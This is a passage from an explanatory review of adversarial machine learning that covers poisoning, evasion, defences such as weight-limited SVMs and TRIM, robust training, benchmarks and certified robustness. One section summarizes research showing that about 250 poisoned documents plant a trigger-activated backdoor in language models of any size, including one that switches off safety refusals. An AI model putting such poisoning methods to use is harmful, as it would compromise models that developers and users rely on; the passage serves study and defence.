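| Targeted | Integrity | None | It misreads one particular stop sign |
| Backdoor | Integrity | The attacker adds the trigger | It misreads stop signs that carry the trigger |

Targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate poisoning can all be written as one bilevel problem. In targeted and backdoor poisoning, the attacker minimizes the sum of two losses, one on ordinary examples with their correct labels and one on the chosen examples with the labels the attacker wants. Minimizing the first loss keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary examples. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker drops the second loss and maximizes the first.

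Cinà and colleagues also distinguish three ways a victim may obtain a model. The victim may train it from scratch on outside data, adapt a network that somebody else has trained, or leave all the training to another company. Ordinary indiscriminate poisoning makes little sense in the last case, because the victim would notice the poor accuracy and reject the model. Sponge poisoning could still work, since it slows the model down without making it less accurate.

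*Clean-label* poisoning removes one limitation of the 2012 attack, which required the attacker to control the labels. The attacker changes an image so slightly that a person still labels it correctly, but a deep network represents it internally as if it were the image the attacker wants misclassified. This approach assumes that the network's internal representation will stay the same. According to Cinà and colleagues, it can fail completely if the victim retrains the whole network.

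Cinà and colleagues criticize several other assumptions in the literature. Some indiscriminate attacks on deep networks require control of almost the entire training set, so their success is unsurprising. Some targeted attacks use the same photograph to compute the poison and to test it. A real camera would capture the object from a different angle and in different light, so the attack might fail. Cinà and colleagues therefore add the test data to the list of things an attacker may or may not know. They also report that nobody had yet established whether indiscriminate poisoning can seriously damage deep networks under practical conditions.

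These criticisms also apply to the Cagliari group's own work, including its 2012 model of an attacker who knows all the training data. That model is still useful for worst-case testing, as long as nobody treats the result as an estimate of the danger in practice.

### A share of the data or a number of samples?

Researchers usually state a poisoning attacker's capability as a percentage of the training data. The SpamBayes attacker controlled 1% of the messages, and Cinà and colleagues consider anything up to 10% of the training set small. For a language model, even a tiny percentage is a lot of text. One earlier study assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

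In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

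The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of 50 as a clear sign of gibberish, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

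Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, and also in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

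With the traffic detector that learns an average, by contrast, an attacker facing twice as much clean data needs twice as many points to move the average equally far. Adding m points at a distance d from the mean of n clean points moves it by m·d/(n + m). The clean data pull the average back, but ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make a language model unlearn the response. This may explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for a backdoor. It can't be the whole explanation, because further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that switched languages.

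Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that developers give a model before release, and they say earlier results on this are inconclusive. Producing gibberish and changing language are also simple behaviours, and more complex ones might require more documents. The experiments therefore do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model.

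They give designers a reason to choose carefully how they measure the amount of data an attacker can poison. If the poison has to outweigh the clean data, a share of the training set is the natural measure. For backdoors in language models, the designer should write down a number of documents and ask whether an outsider could get that many into the training set. A percentage limit would allow the attacker more documents as the training set grew, and could make a large model look safer than it is.

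## What defences follow from modelling the attacker?

Simulating attacks shows a designer where a classifier is weak. The survey's third golden rule, *protect yourself*, covers what to do about it.

Biggio and Roli divide defences into reactive and proactive ones. In a reactive defence, the designer tries to detect new attacks quickly, retrains the classifier often, and has experts check its decisions. Honeypots help detect new attacks by collecting fresh spam and malware. Biggio and Roli concede that in some applications reacting is more convenient and effective than preparing only for attacks that may never happen. But retraining also exposes the classifier to poisoning, which makes the expert checks important.

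Proactive defences are either *security by design* or *security by obscurity*. Security by design assumes the attacker knows everything about the classifier and tries to make it withstand attacks anyway.

Some researchers have used game theory for security by design, as Dalvi and colleagues did with spam. Biggio and Roli object that solving these games for large data sets can take too much computation, and that real attackers may not have the goals the game assumes. A simpler defence starts from one part of the attacker model, the number of features the attacker can change.

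### Spreading the weight

Suppose two malware detectors check an app for the same ten suspicious features and block any app that scores above 5. Detector A gives one feature a weight of 5.5 and the other nine 0.5 each. Detector B gives every feature a weight of 1. An app with all ten features scores 10 on both.

Removing the heaviest feature lowers A's score to 4.5, and the app gets through after one change. In B every removal takes off 1, so the attacker needs five. In general, changing K yes-or-no features can lower a linear score by at most K times the largest weight:

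g(x) − g(x′) ≤ K · ‖w‖∞

Here ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight, 5.5 in A and 1 in B. Keeping it small forces the attacker to make more changes.

However, B can miss malware that A blocks. An app with only the heaviest feature scores 5.5 in A, which blocks it, and 1 in B, which lets it through, even if that feature is a nearly certain sign of malware. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, also point out that a sparse detector, which relies on only a few features, is more compact, but an attacker has to change only those few to evade it.

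Before 2010, spam researchers were already using various rules of thumb to even out weights. A theorem about support vector machines later gave the idea a firmer basis.

### Regularization as protection against noise

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagined an adversary who adds noise δᵢ to the training examples, with a budget c for the total. The learner wants the weights that give the smallest hinge loss under the worst noise:

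minimize over w, b: the maximum of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ − δᵢ)), over all noise with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₁ ≤ c

They proved that if no linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, this is equivalent to an ordinary training problem with no noise in it:

minimize over w, b: c‖w‖∞ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

This is because, for any fixed weights, at least one training example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so any noise that pushes it further in that direction raises its loss by the full amount. The adversary can do the most damage by using the whole budget on that example's most heavily weighted feature, which adds c‖w‖∞ to the loss. Dividing the budget among several examples or features cannot add more.

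The right penalty depends on which norm limits the attacker's changes. An ℓ₁ limit, which suits an attacker who changes a few features a lot, leads to a penalty on the largest weight. An ℓ₂ limit leads to a penalty on the ℓ₂ norm of the weights, as in a standard SVM. A designer who trains a standard SVM has therefore prepared, perhaps unintentionally, for an attacker who changes many features slightly.

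The theorem assumes that all the training examples share one budget, but a malware author can alter every file. If each example has its own budget λ, its worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ‖w‖∞). The two training problems are then no longer the same, but the damage still depends on the largest weight, so the advice to keep that weight small still applies.

### The test on Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tried this on Drebin, a malware detector light enough to run on a phone. Drebin examines an app without running it and records which features the app contains, such as permission to send text messages. A linear SVM then adds up the weights of those features. The secure version, Sec-SVM, trains the same way but keeps every weight within fixed bounds. The researchers chose the bounds by measuring accuracy on ordinary data and under simulated attack.

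The experiments used 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones, with results averaged over ten random splits. Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly blocked 1% of benign apps. The attacker could add any feature but could remove only those in the program code, because an app stops working properly if it loses a permission it needs.

Without an attack, the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM both did nearly as well as the best detector in the test, which caught over 96% of the malware. An attacker with perfect knowledge had to change two features to cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though these figures give 7.5 times. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

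Changes that did not target the detector had much less effect. The detection rate never fell below 90% on malware scrambled with DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects apps from being copied or analysed.

The targeted attack altered feature vectors, and building working apps that match the altered vectors may be harder. Adding a permission is easy, but a small mistake in removing code can break the app. The attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added features, while the attack on Sec-SVM tended to remove them, so evading Sec-SVM may take more extra work than the number of changes indicates. Still, fifteen changes are not many for a determined malware author. With enough changes, the feature vectors of malicious apps became almost the same as those of benign ones, so no learning algorithm could have told them apart.

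### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Another defence by design is to refuse to classify inputs that are too far from the training data. As with backdoors, the classifier can assign regions far from that data to the wrong class without making more errors in training. Biggio and Roli call evasion attacks that end up in these regions *blind-spot* attacks.

For example, the PDF detector that counted /Comment keywords was trained on one malicious file with no comments and one legitimate file with four. If its constant were −0.1 instead of 0.1, a file with twenty comments would score −0.1 and get through, although it resembles neither training file. A rule that rejects files far from both examples would block it. A stricter rule leaves fewer blind spots but also rejects more unusual legitimate files.

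The rule cannot stop a malicious file with exactly four comments. That file has the same feature values as the legitimate example, so its distance from the training data is zero.

On the iCub robot, too, rejection helped mainly against small changes. With larger ones, the 4,096 numbers that the deep network computed for a detergent bottle became indistinguishable from those for a cup, even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup. Biggio and Roli attribute this to the deep network, which can compute very different numbers for two similar images, so replacing or retraining only the small classifier on top can't fix it. They conclude that designers should judge features by how hard they are to manipulate as well as by how well they separate the classes.

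### Cleaning the training data

Defences against poisoning also look for outliers, but in the training data. Biggio and Roli reason that poisoned samples must differ from the rest to have any effect. The designer can remove suspicious samples before training (data *sanitization*) or use a learning algorithm on which outliers have little influence.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, including Biggio, developed TRIM, a defence for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In one of their examples, the model predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their strongest kind of attack changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients, by 93% on average.

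Suppose the training set has N points, of which n are clean. TRIM looks for the model and the set I of n points that fit each other best:

minimize over w, b, I: (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w), summed over the points i in I

The last term is the usual regularization. Trying every possible set of n points would take far too long, so TRIM starts with n points chosen at random and fits a model to them. It then computes the error on all N points, keeps the n with the smallest errors, fits the model again, and repeats this until the result stops changing. It has to repeat these steps because poisoned points can pull the first model towards themselves, which makes their errors small.

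Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on health, loan and housing data. Its mean squared error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained without poison. RONI, an earlier defence that discards training samples if they make the model worse, had an error up to 71 times as large. Standard methods from robust statistics also did much worse, because they were designed for random outliers.

However, the designer has to choose how many points TRIM discards, and seldom knows how much of the data is poisoned. Tests in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) showed that the method depends heavily on this guess. If the guess is too low, some of the poison stays in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards good data, which can raise the error. The 2018 experiments also covered only attacks that raise the overall error, so they are no evidence that TRIM would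 find a backdoor, which leaves the error on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

### Hiding the gradient

Designers who rely on obscurity can keep the training data secret, choose a classifier that is hard to reverse-engineer, or add randomness to the classifier's output. Biggio and Roli say it is still unclear how much randomness hinders an attacker trying to train a surrogate model.

Biggio and Roli are more critical of *gradient masking*, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker. A spam filter could do this by reporting only "spam" or "legitimate" and never the score. A tiny change to a message then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. But the decision boundary is still in the same place, so adding "campus" and "university" still gets the share advertisement through. A spammer can find those words by training a surrogate on the filter's outputs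 and following the surrogate's gradient.

The defences for deep networks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018 had the same weakness. Biggio blames tests that breached Kerckhoffs' principle by simulating an attacker who knew too little about the defence. That criticism is fair, but the attacker's ignorance is only part of the problem, because even an attacker who knows every parameter of a network can fail by following a masked gradient.

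### A web firewall

*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) later applied the idea of limiting the largest weight to web security. It studied firewalls that protect websites from SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a form, for example to log in without a password. The open-source firewall ModSecurity checks each request against 62 rules for such attacks. Each rule that matches adds between 2 and 5 points, and the firewall blocks requests whose total is too high. Experts set the points by hand, much as in a simple spam filter.

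Floris and colleagues learned the weights from data instead. They simulated an attacker who rewrites a malicious query without changing what it does, for instance by inserting comments or writing numbers in another form. The attacker could try up to 2,000 versions on the firewall and see each one's score. Besides the penalty on the largest weight, the researchers tested *adversarial training*, which here means adding rewritten attacks to the training data.

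The table shows the share of attacks caught when the firewall blocks 1% of legitimate requests. The legitimate queries in the first data set came from a program, and those in the second came from real traffic.

| Weights | First set, original attacks | First set, rewritten attacks | Second set, original attacks | Second set, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by experts | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
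| Standard SVM | 86.8% | 63.0% | 99.4% | 70.7% |
| SVM with limited weights | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Standard SVM, adversarial training | 85.3% | 81.4% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| SVM with limited weights, adversarial training | 84.2% | 81.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

Limiting the weights was almost enough by itself on the second data set, but on the first it did slightly worse than a standard SVM, and only adversarial training helped. This is probably because limiting the weights prepares the firewall for an attacker who can switch any rule on or off independently. An attacker rewriting a real attack can't do that, and sometimes sets off other rules by accident. Adversarial training taught the firewall to give more weight to those rules, much as the Cagliari group had earlier treated obscured text in an image as a sign of spam.

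The same program produced the rewritten attacks for training and for testing. It optimized them separately against each model but always used the same seven kinds of rewriting, so an attacker who used a different kind might do better than the attacks in the table.

In the October 2025 keynote, Biggio said that research on norm-bounded attacks had made only small progress in more than twenty years, partly because reliable testing is so difficult, but was more hopeful about systems with few input features and tightly constrained attackers. The firewall is such a system, because it uses 62 yes-or-no features and the attacker's query must still work. An attacker targeting the iCub robot, by contrast, can alter any of the thousands of colour values in an image.

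## How does robust optimization frame the same problem?

Most researchers who study norm-bounded attacks start from a set of permitted changes, such as a small change to every pixel, and say little about who would make them. Their main tool is robust optimization, in which the designer picks the parameters that do best under the worst permitted change. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had already applied it to support vector machines. Researchers on deep networks came to it through a simpler problem, finding the smallest change that fools a network.

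### The smallest change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's output. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to find out what in an image determines that output, not to simulate an attacker. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected to see a different background or a differently shaped object.

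For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label t of the researcher's choice, the problem is:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here δ is the change to the input and f gives the network's label. Because a label changes in jumps, it has no slope to follow, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a loss that falls as the network's score for t rises. They then minimized c‖δ‖ plus this loss. A large c keeps the change small but may leave the label as it was, so they tried several values of c and kept the smallest change that produced the label t.

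The formula describes an error-specific attack because it specifies which wrong label the classifier must output. The survey restates it with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), which makes it error-generic. In both versions, the search produces a distance for each image, whereas Biggio, Corona and colleagues had fixed the distance in advance.

### The worst change in a fixed set

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also fixed the limit in advance, but they used it to train the network as well as to attack it. They complained that nobody could tell what the existing defences guaranteed. Their remedy was to state a set S of changes that a network should withstand, and then to solve:

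minimize over w: E [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss of a network with parameters w on input x with correct label y, and E is the average over ordinary data. Suppose network P has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 2.0 on their worst permitted versions, while network Q has 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training would favour P, but this *min-max* problem favours Q.

In most of their experiments, S was an ℓ∞ ball, so every pixel value could change by up to ε independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

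The inner maximization is an attack on the current network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates it with little computation by treating the loss as a straight line near x. The loss then rises by the sum of each pixel's change times its slope, so the best attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If three pixels have slopes of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss rises by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

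In general the rise is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the limit times the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient. Biggio pointed out in the 2025 keynote that, under this approximation, training against the worst change amounts to ordinary training with ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ as a penalty. For a linear classifier the gradient is proportional to the weights, so this penalty is closely related to the regularization that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor derived.

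A single step is a poor attack when ε is large, because the loss of a deep network is far from linear. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on FGSM images learned to handle those images but had no resistance to a stronger attack. They therefore used projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from a random point inside the permitted region. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already applied PGD to PDF files.

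Training then alternates between the two halves of the problem. The program attacks each batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the attack finds the true worst case. Neither condition quite holds for deep networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their results don't prove this, but the network trained on adversarial examples did hold up when Pintor and colleagues used it as a control in their tests.

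On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack. An ordinary network classified 6.4% correctly against a single FGSM step. The CIFAR-10 network was 45.8% accurate under attack, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory". On unaltered photographs, it was 87.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training.

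Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, explained why robustness can reduce accuracy. Ordinary training uses any feature that correlates with the right answer, however weakly. If a hundred independent features are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature slightly can make the majority wrong. Robust training therefore has to give up the weak features, and a single robust feature that is right 90% of the time becomes the better choice.

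The tutorial also presented a theorem showing that robustness can require more training data. For one artificial kind of data, a single training example is enough for more than 99% accuracy, but a robust classifier needs many more, and the number grows with the number of features. Mądry and Kolter also showed a benefit of robustness, which is that the gradients of robust networks pick out parts of an image that make sense to a person. According to the official NeurIPS abstract, *Adversarial Robustness* would treat robustness as more than a security question. Someone who mainly wants networks to see as people do has less need to ask who the attacker is.

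### Field by field

Biggio and Roli also treat evasion as an optimization problem. If the distance is a norm and the attacker knows the model's parameters, their attack is the inner maximization of the min-max problem, with the loss replaced by the amount by which one class's score exceeds another's. The survey also recommends the outer minimization as an alternative to game theory that takes less computation.

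What separates the approaches is how much the designer decides before the optimization starts. With a norm ball for S, the min-max problem already contains an answer to every field of the attacker model:

| Field | Setting in the min-max problem | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Security violation | Wrong labels, all counted alike | Privacy leaks; attacks that slow the system down |
| Attack specificity | Indiscriminate: an average over all inputs | Attacks on one user or one kind of input |
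| Error specificity | Error-generic: any wrong label will do | Errors that are worse than others |
| Knowledge | Perfect: the attack uses the trained parameters | Attackers who need queries or a surrogate |
| Influence | Test data only | Poisoning and backdoors |
| Permitted changes | Anything inside the ball, for every input | Larger or different changes, such as rotation |

Some of these settings are merely cautious. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label, or who has to work with a surrogate, can do nothing that the attacker in the formula cannot do, so if no change in S produces an error, these attackers fail too. The designer may therefore prepare for a stronger attacker than the system will ever meet. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a seven-step attack computed on the CIFAR-10 network itself left its accuracy at 50.0%. The same attack did less damage when computed on a surrogate,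 leaving accuracy at 64.2% with a separately trained copy and 86.0% with an ordinary network, which is hardly less than without an attack.

Influence and permitted changes are different, because an attacker who goes beyond the assumed settings is not weaker. Training against the worst pixel changes does not protect a network whose training data contain a backdoor. Robustness at one ε is also weak evidence of robustness at a slightly larger one. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3, the limit for which it had been trained, and a designer could not have known this from the 89.3% alone. There is also a natural ceiling on ε because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

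With this setting for attack specificity, the formula applies the worst change to every input, which is odd in security applications. For a spam filter, this would include legitimate mail, as if somebody had reworded a friend's letter to look like an advertisement. Spammers have no reason to do that, and Dalvi and colleagues ruled it out from the start. A filter trained this way would lose some accuracy by defending against such changes.

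The mathematics doesn't require any of this, because S can be any set. A designer could let it contain all versions of a spam message with up to ten changed words and permit no changes to legitimate mail. Floris and colleagues did something similar when they trained a web firewall on rewritten database queries that still worked. Norm balls are popular partly because projecting a point back onto a ball takes one line of code, while projecting a feature vector back onto the set of working programs is hard.

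Some machine learning researchers also state their assumptions. Mądry and colleagues call S their "attack model", say they chose it to capture how similar two images look to a person, and leave better measures of similarity to future work. They also test attackers with less knowledge and measure accuracy at several values of ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared 15 attacks and 16 defences, set out complete threat models, and plotted accuracy against the size of the permitted change, much as a security evaluation curve does.

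The tutorial also went beyond the formula. Mądry and Kolter covered backdoors, model stealing and attacks by query, and when they asked whether limited access to a model makes it secure, they answered "In short: No". On which changes to allow, they listed norms, rotations and shifts, called it an important question "(that we put aside)", and argued that networks have to withstand small norm-bounded changes in any case. That is reasonable, since a network that fails against tiny changes will hardly do better when an attacker has more freedom. For Biggio and Roli, however, deciding which changes to allow is part of the designer's first task, and much of the disagreement is about whether that decision can wait. Gilmer and colleagues soon asked whether any real attacker is limited to small norm-bounded changes.

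### Minimum distance and maximum confidence

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They expect an attacker to use the whole perturbation budget, so they recommend testing security with maximum-confidence attacks at increasing budgets. They argue that minimum-distance examples allow conclusions only about an average level of perturbation, not about the worst case.

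The argument can be checked with small numbers. Suppose that the smallest changes that fool classifier A on five images have sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is 0.4. For classifier B, all five distances are 0.4, so the average is the same. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 can fool A on the first two images and B on none:

| Limit on the change | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
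| Accuracy of A | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy of B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The average hides this difference, so the objection applies to Szegedy and colleagues, who reported averages. But every row of the table can be computed from the five distances alone. Keeping the individual distances therefore gives the whole security evaluation curve with one search per image, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for every limit. If both kinds of search work perfectly, they give the same curve, because some permitted change fools the classifier exactly when the smallest change that fools it is within the limit.

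The average is also meaningful, since it equals the area under the curve. For A, this area is 0.1 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 0.4. The "security value" in the Cagliari group's course slides is the same kind of summary.

The survey acknowledged that minimum-norm attacks help measure how sensitive a model is, but it underrated how much they reveal about security. The group's later work suggests this too. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues built their curves from the smallest successful change for each image. Members of the group also published a minimum-norm attack in 2021 and another, σ-zero, at ICLR in 2025.

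The objection does hold when the attacker has only a surrogate, because an attack that barely fools the surrogate may fail on the target. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests of transfer between networks, minimum-distance examples fooled two other networks 5.9% and 26.2% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes to the inputs, the rates rose to 43% and 98%. Biggio and Roli add that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences that had withstood minimum-distance ones.

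Even here the two methods can be combined, since the enlarged examples started as minimum-distance ones. A designer who assumes perfect knowledge can use either kind of attack and should report the full curve. To model an attacker with limited knowledge, the designer has to let the attack go well past the surrogate's boundary, up to the attacker's budget.

### A common benchmark

Fixing S makes it possible to rank defences from different laboratories. *RobustBench* (2021) does this for image classifiers with public leaderboards. It excludes some kinds of defence, such as classifiers whose gradients are zero, because standard attacks tend to fail on them even when they aren't robust. It tests the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square uses only queries to the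 model. The organizers also invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model, since developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

Minimum-distance attacks seem to add little in this setting. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left FAB out of its tests because it was much less effective than the other attacks against the models concerned. But FAB is only one minimum-distance attack, and AttackBench found others that did very well.

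The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for changes of up to 8 out of 255 lists 98 models, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. None is newer than 2024. The most robust, by Amini and colleagues, classifies 75.28% of the images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% in 2017, so the gain is about 30 percentage points, or somewhat more because the 2017 attack was weaker. Biggio's description of this research as "small progress" therefore seems harsh. It is easier to defend from a security engineer's point of view, because the best model still misclassifies about one image in four when an attacker may shift each colour value by about 3%, even though the task has only ten classes and very small images.

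Bunzel's main concern is that robust models are less accurate on ordinary inputs, a loss that the leaderboards do not show. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, 5.9 points better than the most robust model. On average the 98 models trail it by 12 points. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. For the 41 models where Bunzel found the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training, the average gap was 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 14 points for the ten models with an exact match. A company deciding whether to use such a model would have to weigh a definite loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs against an attack that may never come, so it needs some idea of who might attack.

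*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a different network with the same architecture, by Bartoldson and colleagues, as first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they asked why the benchmark was still unsolved after years of work. They fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the network, the amount of training and the quality of the data. The formulas predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power.

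They then showed attacked images to people, who also scored about 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. The human study was small, but the two results agree, and they show a weakness in the choice of S. Researchers chose the ball to represent changes that preserve a picture's content, but some changes inside it alter that content. A network that "misclassifies" such an image may be right, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target.

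### Proofs, and what they cover

A precise S also makes it possible to prove robustness. A *certified* defence comes with a calculation showing that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. If 40% of test images are both correctly classified and certified at a given limit, and the best known attack fails on 60%, the true robust accuracy at that limit is between 40% and 60%.

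Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the main ways of computing a certificate. *Interval bound propagation* replaces every input value with a range and follows the ranges through the network. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If the final ranges show that the winning class still scores highest, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

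But the ranges tend to be too wide. If two units both compute x₁, their difference is always 0, but the method tracks only each unit's range, 0.9 to 1.1, and so allows a difference of up to 0.2 either way. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. The method therefore needs special training, restricts the choice of architecture, and takes a lot of time and memory on large networks.

*Randomized smoothing* works with almost any network. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and answers with the most frequent class. The certified radius, measured in the ℓ₂ norm, is

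r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies in the top class, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the share in the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.64. The result holds with high probability because the shares are estimated from a sample.

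Cullen and colleagues support this research but argue that certificates may at present provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate gives a distance to the nearest input with a different *predicted* class, but it does not show that the current prediction is correct. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would be useless, yet all its predictions could be certified. More seriously, an image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate.

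This causes no trouble in laboratory tests, where researchers know the correct labels and start from unaltered images. Once the system is in use, nobody knows the correct label or whether an image has been altered. Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can reliably act only on a *missing* certificate. They also warn that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to plan their search, since each one marks a region where no successful change exists. They add that norm-based certificates do not cover rotations, backdoors or model stealing.

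Their conclusion is slightly too strong when the attacker really is limited. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a speed limit sign with a certified radius of 0.64. If nobody could have changed the photograph by more than 0.5, the original lies within the radius and gets the same label, so an attack cannot have caused any mistake. But an attacker who could change it by 2 may have started from a stop sign and moved the image deep into the region of speed limit signs. The certificate would be identical in both cases, and the user could tell which one applies only by knowing the attacker's capability.

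## What do the tutorials teach, and is their history right?

The attacker model begins on the third page of the survey, but on slide 49 of 156 in the talk Biggio gave in Trieste in November 2018, which was based on his tutorial with Roli. He uses much of the first 48 slides to convince the audience that they need an attacker model.

### The order of the slides

The talk opens with uses of pattern recognition from the 1960s, which Biggio calls specialised applications for professional users. Its current examples, self-driving cars and voice assistants, are consumer products. This change matters for security because many more outsiders can talk to a voice assistant than could have tampered with a physicist's bubble chamber.

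Biggio then recalls that hackers defeated the fingerprint readers of two iPhone models within days of their release. He asks whether only older methods are vulnerable, and answers with slides of a deep network that takes a slightly altered school bus for an ostrich, and of a man whose specially made spectacle frames cause a face recogniser to identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich. He then asks whether only image recognition is vulnerable, and answers with a speech recogniser that transcribes a harmless sentence as a command to open a website, and a malicious program that gets past a deep network for detecting malware after a few bytes are added to it.

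After these examples, Biggio returns to SpamAssassin, where the audience can check an attack by adding up a few weights. He uses image spam as an example of designers who only react, which leads to the three golden rules and the attacker model. He simulates evasion first on the share advertisement, then on nonlinear classifiers, and finally on deep networks. The audience has already seen the gradient attack by then, so the school bus looks like one more use of it. The order of the slides supports Biggio's version of the history long before the timeline appears near the end.

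The talk also explains why the changes that fool deep networks can be so small. A photograph has many pixels, and their effects add up. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.01 with respect to every input, and an attacker can change each input by 0.01. The attacker can then shift the score by about 0.08 on a digit with 784 pixels, but by 15 on a photograph with 150,000 colour values. Linear classifiers can have the same weakness. On one slide, Biggio compares attacks that make two linear SVMs misclassify a 9 as an 8. An imperceptible change of size 0.47 is enough to fool the weakly regularized SVM, while the strongly regularized one requires a change of 1.7.

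Defences against evasion follow directly, since most of them make the classifier less sensitive to such changes. For poisoning, Biggio starts again with the share advertisement and goes through the same steps of problem, gradient and defence. He then briefly covers privacy attacks and backdoors, which completes the grid.

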